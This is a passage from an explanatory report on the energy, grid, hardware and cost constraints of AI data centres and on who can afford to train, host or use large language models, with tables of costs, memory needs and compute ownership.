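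Computing in data centres has grown much faster than its electricity use. Patterson and colleagues cite a study that found a 550% rise in data-centre computing capacity between 2010 and 2018 and only a 6% rise in energy use. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports a 340% rise in workload and a 20–70% rise in electricity use. The size of the rebound can't be worked out from these totals, because they don't show how much of the growth happened because computing became cheaper. If that caused all the growth up to 2018, the rebound cancelled slightly more than the entire saving, which would make it a case of the Jevons paradox. If people would have wanted that much computing anyway, there was no rebound and efficiency prevented a sixfold rise in electricity use.

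The same problem affects the most direct study of AI training. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) estimated the energy used to train 234 models from Epoch AI's database. They multiplied the number of chips by training time when developers reported both. Otherwise, they based the estimate on the number of operations, assuming chips ran at 27% of peak speed. Training energy rose exponentially from 2013 to 2025, and models trained on more efficient chips used more energy in total.

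But efficient chips are also recent chips, and recent models are bigger for several reasons. Developers found that larger models performed better, received far more money from investors, and were competing with one another. Any of these would produce the same correlation. Morand and colleagues also measure software efficiency as training operations per parameter, which by the training rule is six times the number of training tokens. This measure rises when a developer trains a small model for longer to make it cheap to run. They describe their results as "consistent with rebound effect", but the results are equally consistent with growth from other causes.

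*Expert Assessment* (2025) cites a 2022 paper from Meta, which reported that efficiency gains had led the company to develop new uses of AI while its electricity demand for AI kept rising. Meta was in a position to know why its engineers started those projects, but this kind of account gives no estimate of what would have happened without the efficiency gains.

A better test would be a price cut on an unchanged model. Researchers could compare the change in its customers' use with the change among similar customers whose prices stayed the same, or a provider could offer discounts at random. They would also have to check whether any extra use had moved from another model. Most past price cuts don't isolate the effect of price because the product improved at the same time. GPT-4o, for example, launched at between a sixth and a quarter of GPT-4's launch price and was a better model. Many people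 also pay a flat subscription or nothing, so cheaper computing affects them only when the provider relaxes its limits or gives them a model that does more work per answer.

Some rebound is very likely. If every token took ten times the chip time and electricity, running a coding agent all day would cost roughly ten times as much, and many users would give it up. Whether the rebound exceeds the saving is unknown. The answer may hardly matter in the short run, because companies short of computing capacity use whatever they free up. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. OpenAI used the gains from better chips to do more computation.

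### The forecast that training emissions would shrink

In 2022 Patterson and colleagues predicted that the total carbon footprint of machine-learning training would level off and then shrink within the decade if everyone in the field adopted four practices: efficient model designs, specialised chips, large cloud data centres, and locations with clean electricity. They calculated that together these practices had cut the energy needed to train a transformer of a given quality 83-fold in four years, and the emissions 747-fold.

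Their second example was GLaM, a Google model that outperformed GPT-3 and took 2.8 times less energy to train. They also measured Google's energy use during one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Machine learning accounted for 10% to 15% of the total each time, even though people were using it more. This was good evidence that efficiency had kept pace with demand until then, at one unusually efficient company. However, Google's total consumption was growing, so a steady share still meant more electricity for machine learning every year.

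Training has since used more electricity, contrary to the forecast. GLaM's training took 0.004% of the electricity Google used in 2020, while Grok 4's final training run would have taken 2%. Morand and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than a year after the forecast, used about 33 gigawatt-hours, roughly 25 times as much as GPT-3. In their simulation, emissions from training new models rose even when electricity became 25% cleaner every year from 2019.

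Developers adopted much of the advice. Mixture-of-experts designs, specialised accelerators and very large data centres are now standard at the frontier, although many new sites burn gas. These changes reduced the energy needed to train a model of a given quality, but developers went on to train better models, and computation per frontier run has grown far faster than chips have improved. The forecast has a few years left to run. For it to come true, developers would have to slow the growth of their training runs, or electricity would have to become clean much faster than it has so far.

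## Can electricity and chips be supplied fast enough?

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand. World electricity consumption was 28,600 TWh in 2025, and the IEA forecasts 30,700 TWh in 2027, an increase more than four times the growth it expects from data centres between 2025 and 2030. Delivering power to a particular site by a particular date is much harder than generating enough of it. Making enough memory for AI chips will also be much harder until at least late 2027.

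### How much of the total is AI?

Data centres run AI, but they also store files, run websites and process payments. The IEA counts a site as AI-focused if it has large numbers of servers with accelerators. Its growth figures imply that these sites used roughly 140 TWh in 2025, an average of 16 gigawatts. The IEA (2026) expects them to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much, while Kauf estimates 40% growth at conventional sites. AI-focused sites would then use about half of all data-centre electricity.

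According to Ostrovsky, AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the present trend continues. That is much higher than the IEA's figure of 465 TWh, which works out to an average of 53 gigawatts for the whole world. For comparison, all of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025.

The 100 gigawatts is the most the sites could draw, while the 53 is what they would use on average. EPRI found that the large data centres it examined used 75% of their connected capacity over a year. At that rate, the sites would use 75 gigawatts on average, still 40% more than the IEA's world figure. It is also unclear whether the trend covers the world or only the United States. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) cites a report by Epoch AI and EPRI that gives 100 gigawatts as the world total. If that is right, the gap is 40%, but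 it is much larger if the figure covers only the United States.

Most of the remaining difference comes from the method. Ostrovsky extends a trend in which power roughly doubles every year. The IEA starts from the electronics industry's projections of accelerator shipments, which rise only 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030. The IEA's projection therefore already allows for shortages, while the trend is closer to how much power AI companies would use if they could get it.

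### Enough energy, too few connections

For most of the year, American power stations can generate far more than their customers use, because utilities build for the few hours when demand peaks. Gillett argues that the country has enough energy and that the problem is connecting new data centres, and the power stations to supply them, to the grid.

Before a large project connects, the grid operator studies how it would change power flows on nearby lines and whether the grid needs upgrades. Operators usually take applications in order of arrival, so a valuable project can wait behind a less important one. The median wait to connect a power station rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. For power stations that began operating in 2025, the median time from request to operation was five years, according to *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch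 up* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

The shortage delays new connections rather than causing blackouts. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that utilities generally don't connect customers they can't serve reliably. He also said utilities "got out of practice" at building during 25 years of little growth in demand. He estimates that about half of the growth now comes from data centres, and the rest from electric vehicles, electric heating and new factories.

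The mismatch between the growth of US data centres' power use and the growth of the grid is smaller than a widely reported comparison suggests. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) cites the insurance broker Howden, which found that the power going to US data centres has grown by 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by 2%. But data centres took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so growth of 19% would use about 1% of the grid, or half of what the grid adds in a year.

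National averages, though, understate the demand on utilities in regions where data centres cluster. Data centres account for 20–30% of electricity demand in some of these regions, and the IEA finds that more than half of planned capacity is in existing clusters.

### The grid queue

The IEA reports that a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. Developers can build a data centre in one or two years.

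By December 2024, large customers in Texas had asked to connect 63 gigawatts of demand, about three quarters of it for data centres. Total requests reached 130 gigawatts four months later and more than 230 gigawatts by January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 gigawatts. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

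Developers will not build most of this. Goldman Sachs notes that they often apply in several regions at once and go ahead only at the best site. The grid operator may still have to study every application, so speculative ones delay serious ones. Signed agreements give a better idea of which projects are real. According to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*, US projects with 183 gigawatts of demand have signed construction or supply agreements with utilities, while about 600 gigawatts of proposals are still looking for power.

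Some grid operators no longer accept every request to connect. The Canadian province of Alberta temporarily limited new data-centre connections to 1.2 gigawatts after receiving requests for 16 gigawatts, more than its peak demand. AEP Ohio, a utility, has paused all new data-centre connections, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. Other operators now ask for larger deposits and proof that a project is ready, which should remove many duplicate requests.

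### Transformers and gas turbines

Long-distance lines carry electricity at high voltage, and transformers lower the voltage in stages to a level that equipment can use. An executive at the data-centre developer Hut 8 told Construction Dive that a finished building can still have no power because electrical equipment like this has not arrived.

In April 2026, the IEA put the average wait for a transformer at two to three years. Business Report gives more than three years for the large units that connect power stations to the grid. NYU DRI gives four to five years, up from two to two and a half years before the AI boom. Whichever figure is right, a developer who orders a transformer when construction begins will probably finish the building before it arrives.

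NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, and names power equipment as the main cause. China is the largest producer of this equipment, so a trade dispute could lengthen the delays.

Buyers wait about five years for new gas turbines. Orders worldwide rose by 70% in 2025, and the leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 gigawatts of turbines a year. Data centres account for only part of this demand. Buyers in the United States ordered about 54 gigawatts in 2025, and the IEA could trace around 10% of that to projects that would power data centres directly. Another 24 gigawatts was for states where data centres use a lot of power or are growing fast.

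Gas turbine manufacturers are expanding cautiously after a long period of weak orders. GE Vernova plans to make 24 gigawatts of turbines a year by 2028, and Siemens Energy plans to go from 17 gigawatts a year in 2024 to 30 by 2028–2030. Both plan to expand mostly within their existing factories.

### Memory chips

Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data much faster than the memory in an ordinary computer. The IEA reports that Nvidia-class systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte requires three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of conventional memory, so a factory that switches to it produces less memory overall.

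Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks fell from almost four months of supply to about three weeks. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

The supply of memory chips limits how many data centres companies can fill, even where power is available. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory makers can supply enough for at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year until 2027. Five years at that rate would support 125 gigawatts worldwide. To reach 100 gigawatts in the United States alone by 2030, American companies would need either most of that supply or a rapid expansion in memory production after 2027.

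Chip factories also depend on helium, which cools their equipment and has no substitute in making advanced chips. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, which had bought more than half their helium from the Gulf, have been using stockpiles and buying from other suppliers.

### Workers and money

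*The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists skilled labour among the shortages that threaten even projects backed by big technology companies. EnergyNow (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the US power industry would need another 207,000 transmission and grid-connection workers and 300,000 people in manufacturing, construction and operations to add 300 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030. Nearly one in five electricians is 55 or older. Fortune (2026) reports that Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, expects large labour shortages in the energy industry even if the data centres get built. Higher wages can attract electricians from other work quickly, but training new ones takes years.

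Money has been easier to find. The IEA estimates that data centres will need $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030. Leading cloud companies plan to spend $715 billion in 2026, more than the United States invests in its whole energy sector in a year. This spending will absorb almost all the cash their businesses generate, so they are borrowing more. Even so, Epoch AI concludes from a study of Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing.

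Financing could change faster than any of the other limits. A transformer factory's output is fairly predictable, but lenders can withdraw within weeks if they stop believing that AI will earn enough. The IEA notes that the share prices of established cloud companies and chip designers have stagnated since late 2025.

### Local opposition

Residents object to data centres' noise and their use of water, electricity and land, and have stopped some projects. The IEA cites a count of 20 US projects, worth an estimated $98 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. In a Gallup poll cited by Business Report, 71% of Americans said they would oppose an AI data centre in their area.

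On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, as Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of certain developments. Among the results elsewhere:

- Five measures banned data centres completely, and twelve banned large ones or allowed only narrow exceptions.
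- Three measures in Maine imposed six-month moratoriums.
- Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, refused to rezone four areas of residential land, which would have allowed data centres there.
- In Ashville, Ohio, voters rejected the terms guiding the village's negotiations with the developer EdgeConneX.
- Boulder City, Nevada, refused to allow data centres on a site in the Eldorado Valley.
- Janesville, Wisconsin, will require a public vote on a proposed data centre at its GM/JATCO site if the project costs more than $450 million.

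Ohio had 21 of the 41 data centre measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury among the Ohio towns that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts, a fortieth of what a one-gigawatt site would use.

The vote was lopsided, but its effect on total supply is hard to judge. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding, and a ban in one town doesn't prevent a developer from building in another, though moving requires a new site and often a new grid application. Developers have also shown little interest in remote land. Kauf reports that 19 of the 21 large AI sites they are building in the United States are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. Further votes are due in December in Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota.

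### What a one-gigawatt site costs

A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. The IEA says that large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 per megawatt-hour. At that price, the electricity costs about $526 million a year.

An advanced AI data centre costs $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt to build and equip, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power station of the same capacity. The table uses the midpoint of that range, spread over five years, which is about how long chips stay competitive with newer ones.

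| Cost of a one-gigawatt site | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and chips | $45 billion ÷ 5 | $9.0 billion |
| Grid electricity at $60 per MWh | 8.76 million × $60 | $0.53 billion |
| Grid electricity at $120 per MWh | 8.76 million × $120 | $1.05 billion |
| On-site gas power at $200 per MWh | 8.76 million × $200 | $1.75 billion |

At the lower grid price, electricity makes up less than 6% of the total, so doubling the price raises the total by less than 6%. The calculation leaves out interest, staff and repairs. The buildings will also last much longer than five years, and a site that runs at 75% of its capacity uses only 6.6 TWh. These simplifications don't change the conclusion that a developer who can afford the chips can afford the electricity.

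Delay costs far more, because a finished site without power loses its owner $750 million of the equipment's useful life every month, which is more than a year's electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour. Developers can limit this loss by postponing the delivery of chips, but they still lose the income and fall behind competitors. On-site gas at $200 costs $1.2 billion a year more than cheap grid power, the same as a seven-week delay. Developers are therefore willing to pay electricity prices that would put an aluminium smelter out of business.

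### On-site gas

Developers most often avoid the queue for a grid connection by building their own gas-fired power stations. Ostrovsky reports that xAI got a 140-megawatt data centre in Tennessee running in 122 days by installing turbines. The largest data centre to have used on-site generation as its main supply, also in Tennessee, started with more than 400 megawatts of turbines and used fewer once it had a 150-megawatt grid connection.

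Reliability makes this expensive. Data centres typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year, while a single turbine is available only 85% to 95% of the time. If a one-gigawatt site has ten 100-megawatt turbines, each available 95% of the time and failing independently, all ten will be running only 60% of the time. With 13 turbines, at least ten will be running for all but about 27 hours a year, and with 15, for all but about half an hour. The IEA's analysis finds that matching the reliability of a grid connection, with backup, takes 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines or more for each gigawatt of demand.

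Spare turbines do not help if the one pipeline supplying them all fails, so a site may also need stored fuel or diesel generators. The IEA estimates a cost of $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour in the United States with turbines available 85% of the time. In Europe, where gas is more expensive, matching the grid's reliability costs $190 to $300, which helps explain why nearly all of these projects are American. The turbines also pollute the air nearby.

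The wait for new turbines may also be as long as the wait for a grid connection. Developers plan more than 100 gigawatts of on-site gas generation. In February 2026, the IEA examined satellite images of 50 gigawatts of on-site projects and found that three quarters had not begun site preparation. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts to be running worldwide by 2030, enough for 9 to 20 gigawatts of data-centre demand after allowing for spare turbines. In the United States, that would cover 6% to 13% of the growth in data-centre capacity.

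Small nuclear reactors will arrive even later. Data-centre companies have announced plans for 45 gigawatts of them, but the first will probably not start operating until around 2030.

### Using less power at peak times

A cheaper method is to use the grid's spare capacity. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, and did so when the grid was under most strain. That is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year, though a site would more often cut only part of its power, for longer.

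For the one-gigawatt site, 0.25% of the yearly cost of construction and chips is $23 million, which a developer would recover by opening one day earlier. Osmonbekov reports that some utilities already offer provisional connections on these terms, and Martucci finds that developers are accepting flexible arrangements they once thought too unwieldy.

They had good reasons not to do so before. The grid is usually under most strain on hot afternoons, when many customers are also using AI services, and a cut during training can interrupt thousands of chips that have to work in step. The grid operator also has to trust that the site will reduce its demand when asked, because a failure to do so could affect everyone else. The 76 gigawatts is also a national total, which does not help a site whose nearest power line is already full.

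Batteries solve part of this problem. They can charge overnight and supply the data centre during the peak, so the chips keep running while the site draws less from the grid. Ostrovsky points out that current systems run out after a few hours. They work well for an evening peak but not for a week of still, cold weather. They also generate no electricity, so the grid still has to supply the power that charges them.

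### Spreading the work over several sites

Ostrovsky expects companies to train single models across several linked data centres, which lets a developer use smaller grid connections and spare capacity in different regions.

However, the chips wait longer for one another's results when the data has to travel between cities. Developers can shorten the wait with faster fibre-optic links or with methods that exchange results less often, but both add cost or complexity. Spreading the work across sites does not reduce the total power needed, so it eases the limits on single sites but not a national shortage of transformers or memory. It is less useful for everyday requests, which companies can already send to any data centre with room.

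### Will power slow AI before 2030?

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats electricity as the tightest limit on American computing capacity. Company leaders say much the same. Gillett quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that "every data center in the future will be power-limited", and Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. These executives would benefit from faster permits, but their companies are also spending money as if the shortage were real.

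Data centres often open late. Goldman Sachs finds that only about 72% of those due to open within the next four quarters did so on time, and that projects due later are less reliable. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov she expects 50% to 60% of US projects to miss the one-to-two-year timetable that companies hope for. But most of these projects are delayed rather than cancelled. Business Report notes that developers usually finish a project once construction starts, because by then they have secured most of the labour, equipment and money.

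Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably manage to supply the power. US generation has hardly grown for decades, but demand hadn't either, so the lack of growth is poor evidence that utilities can't build. AI companies can also outbid almost any other customer, as the one-gigawatt site shows. Construction so far gives this view some support, since the IEA's satellite tracking found that AI data centre capacity more than tripled in 18 months.

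High bids can't increase the supply of electrical transformers or memory chips within a month, though. They mostly determine which buyers get the ones that factories are already making. So for the next two or three years, the IEA's projection looks more realistic than a continued doubling.

Even under that projection, electricity use at AI-focused sites would rise 3.3-fold in five years. If chips kept improving by 30–40% a year, the same sites could do roughly 12 to 18 times as much computation in 2030 as in 2025, or about 1.7 times more each year. That would be a sharp slowdown for a company like OpenAI, whose computing power has recently grown about fourfold a year. Customers would still have much more AI available every year, at prices that depend on how fast demand grows.

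The IEA expects the physical limits to ease after 2030 and thinks demand could then exceed its central projection. How soon they ease depends on whether manufacturers trust the forecasts enough to build new factories, and they have reason to hesitate. Lovins (2025) recalls that the US coal industry claimed in 1999 that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020, which proved badly wrong, and warns that the present boom could lead to hundreds of billions of dollars in unnecessary construction. If turbine and transformer makers hold back for fear of overbuilding, the waits for their equipment will last longer. If they expand and AI demand falls short, utilities and their customers may be paying for idle power stations long after the chips are obsolete.

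## Who can train, run or use these models?

Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but anyone with a phone and an internet connection can ask a chatbot a question for free. An organisation can also download a large open-weight model and run it on its own accelerators, or run a small one on a laptop.

| Activity | Hardware | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training and running older machine learning | An office computer | Nothing extra |
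| Training a frontier model | 100,000 accelerators or more | About $500 million for the final run, and several times that with research |
| Hosting a large open-weight model | 8 to 64 accelerators | $300,000 to $2 million for the chips |
| Running a small model locally | A phone, laptop or gaming graphics card | Nothing extra, or up to $2,500 for a card |
| Paying for access over the internet | Any connected device | From nothing to about $10,000 a year per person |

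An office computer is enough for the older methods because their models are small. The council's 50,000 weights take up a fifth of a megabyte, at four bytes each. Even the 278-million-parameter network that produced the embeddings in the German tests takes up only 1.1 gigabytes (GB).

### How much memory a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all of its parameters in memory:

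memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually release models at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB. An H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs two. It would fit on one of the newer H200s, which have 141 GB, but with almost no room for anything else. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits shrinks the model to 35 GB, and an 8-billion-parameter model to 4 GB.

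*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) gives typical memory sizes for the devices researchers use. The last column below assumes 4-bit parameters and leaves half the memory free for other software and the context, which allows a billion parameters per gigabyte of memory.

| Device | Memory | Largest practical model |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphone | 4–8 GB | 4–8 billion parameters |
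| Gaming graphics card, about $300 | 8–12 GB | 8–12 billion |
| Laptop | 16–32 GB | 16–32 billion |
| Desktop | 32–64 GB | 32–64 billion |
| Machine in a university cluster | 128–512 GB | 128–512 billion |

Stoltz and colleagues estimate that a common gaming graphics card can hold 16 to 24 billion parameters at 4 bits each, but a model of that size would fill the card's memory.

The key-value cache, which holds the context, also needs memory. In Llama 3.1 8B, it takes up about an eighth of a megabyte per token, so 10,000 tokens add 1.3 GB. At the model's maximum of 128,000 tokens, the cache reaches 17 GB, which is four times the size of the 4-bit model and too much for a 16 GB laptop.

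Memory speed determines how fast a model generates text, because the computer reads the active parameters for every token. A laptop that reads 100 GB a second can produce at most 25 tokens a second with a 4 GB model, which is faster than most people read. With a 35 GB model, a desktop with equally fast memory would produce fewer than three tokens a second.

### How good are the models that anyone can download?

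In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 performed as well as the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model that LG released that July answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier, and the best model in July scored 87%. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

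Models that run on phones are further behind. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that one of them, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, scores as well on a short coding test as GPT-4o, a leading model in May 2024. This is weak evidence about other kinds of task.

The largest open-weight models are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached five months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports wider gaps in some fields, including six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for following furniture assembly from photographs.

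Public benchmarks, which developers can see in advance, probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The longer estimate is the better guide for someone with an unusual task.

### Hosting a large model

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.78 trillion parameters. They take up 1,560 GB, or about 4.5 bits each on average, though Moonshot stores some of them at 16 bits.

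The chipmaker AMD (2026) loaded the model onto eight of its MI355X accelerators, which have 309 GB of memory each. The parameters took up 205 GB on each chip, and a conversation of a million tokens added about 15 GB per chip, nearly all of it cache. That left about 89 GB per chip, enough for at most six more such conversations. AMD confirmed that the model answered mathematics problems correctly but did not report how fast it ran.

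Kimi K3 needs more chips if each chip has less memory. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB in total, which is too little. The deployment report *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes a user's setup with two servers of eight H200s each. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for serving many customers at once, according to the cloud company Northflank.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the H100's release price as $34,000. At that price, 16 chips would cost $544,000 and 64 would cost $2.2 million, not including the rest of the servers. A large hospital group or university could afford this, but a town council could not justify the expense.

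### Training at the frontier

At $34,000 each, the 100,000 chips used for Grok 4 would have cost $3.4 billion. But developers can rent chips instead of buying them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing capacity from cloud companies. Anthropic has also agreed to rent a whole data centre and part of another from xAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

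Renting computing hardware avoids the cost of buying it but is still very expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Matching an existing model takes far less computation than building the first one of its kind. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1/86 of the estimate for Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4 and scored about the same on the index (148.2 against 147.4). At Grok 4's cost per operation, Kimi K2.5's final training run would have cost roughly $6 million, and experiments would have added several times that. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and an index score doesn't capture everything a model can do. But even if the ratio is off by a factor of three, a company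 with tens of millions of dollars can train a model that would have been at the frontier half a year earlier.

### Who has the accelerators?

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI bases these estimates on company accounts, analysts' figures and studies of data centres. It converts different chips into H100 equivalents by peak speed, which doesn't always match performance in practice.

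Much of this capacity is for rent, so ownership overstates how few organisations use it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
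| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that frontier labs together probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips. The rest probably ran smaller companies' models, open-weight models, and systems for uses such as advertising, biology and robotics.

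AI computing power is even more concentrated by country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses data on the performance, cost, power needs, owner and location of 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. The United States had about 75% of their total performance and China 15%. Companies' share grew quickly over the period, while that of governments and universities shrank. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and cost $7 billion. The cost of leading systems had been doubling every year, faster than any university's budget grows. Epoch AI adds that Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, now play only marginal roles.

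A dataset of known systems can miss those that their owners don't disclose, but customs records give a similar result for the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from trade and production data that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The remaining 18% went to other countries, which have nearly four fifths of the world's people.

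Estimates of China's share vary because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In Epoch AI's ownership data, Chinese companies hold just over 5% of the world total, excluding smuggled chips. A separate estimate is that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 raises China's share to more than 8%, so smuggling probably explains most of the difference from the customs figure. Chinese developers have the money and electricity they need, so they are short of chips mainly because of the US restrictions.

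### What 30 gigawatts would mean elsewhere

Epoch AI expects AI data centres in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. It compares 30 gigawatts with the average output of each country's power stations in 2024:

| Country | 30 GW as a share of average generation |
|---|---|
| China | 2.5% |
| United States | 5% |
| Japan | 25% |
| France | 50% |
| United Kingdom | 90% |

Britain therefore could not copy the American build-out without nearly doubling its electricity generation, but it could still take part on a smaller scale. Training Grok 4 drew 126 megawatts, about 0.4% of average British generation, and the largest data centre now planned, at 3.3 gigawatts, would use about 9%. By 2030, however, a single training run of 4 to 16 gigawatts would need between an eighth and a half of what the country generates today.

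People can use AI far from the data centres that run it. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a frontier model takes around ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. A country with little spare power can buy the service from abroad, as long as it is willing to depend on the supplier.

### Universities and public computing

Several governments pay for computing that researchers could not afford themselves. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource pilot gives researchers computing time contributed by federal agencies and companies. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 H100-generation accelerators. It could repeat GPT-3's training in under two days, but repeating Grok 4's, which took 246 million chip-hours, would take more than five years.

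Researchers can train useful models on public supercomputers. Stoltz and colleagues list Apertus, from the Swiss National AI Initiative, among the few models whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the parameters. Its developers trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is close to the estimate for Kimi K2.5 and about one-eightieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

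Adapting an existing model is cheap enough for almost any university. If a language department fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of a local language, the run would take 6 × 8 billion × 10 million, or 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. Training needs more memory than inference, commonly around 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer also stores corrections to the parameters and running averages of those corrections. This run would need 128 GB, which two H100s can hold, and they would finish in about ten minutes. India's government rents accelerators to universities and start-ups at a subsidised 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar, so the run would cost well under a dollar there, though finding 10 million tokens of good text in the language would be much harder.

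### What users pay

The cloud company Thunder Compute gives the price of using Kimi K3 over the internet as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, processing the 5 million tokens in the council's letters would cost $15 a year, and answers of five tokens each would add 75 cents.

Running an agent costs far more. At Kimi K3's prices, with cached tokens at a tenth of the input price, Hausfather's eight weeks of coding would cost about $1,460, or $9,500 a year at the same rate. For a software company in California, this would be very little compared with a salary. The World Bank classes a country as low-income if its national income is below roughly $1,100 per person a year, so eight weeks of coding would cost more than the average person's annual income there.

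Open weights don't guarantee a low price. Tunguz (2026) compares prices for a mix of nine input tokens to one output token and finds that the median leading open-weight model is only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though the cheapest is about 90% cheaper.

The price of a given level of ability falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collected current and past prices for running benchmarks and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Unlike a price per token, this measure accounts for the fact that newer models often write more tokens per answer. If the trend holds for two years, work equal to Hausfather's would then cost between $95 and $380 a year. The same study notes that much of the progress in top scores has come from using more expensive models, so people who always want the best model may not pay less each year.

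Prices are falling because models, software and hardware have improved, even though rents for accelerator chips have risen by about 30% in 2026 as OpenAI and Anthropic compete for capacity.

Most chatbot users pay nothing, though the free versions limit how much they can do. Stoltz and colleagues point out that investors have been covering OpenAI's losses, probably in the hope that users will find it hard to leave and accept higher prices later. Free access could therefore become more limited or come with advertising.

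### Depending on a few suppliers

Customers who rent access to a model depend on decisions the supplier makes for its own reasons. Stoltz and colleagues warn social scientists that a company can withdraw a model, and cite research showing that OpenAI's models may change even within one version. A researcher who repeats an experiment a year later may get different results and be unable to find out why. Instructions written for one model may also work badly on another, which makes switching harder. Stoltz and colleagues advise starting with a small open model and testing it on hand-labelled examples from the task.

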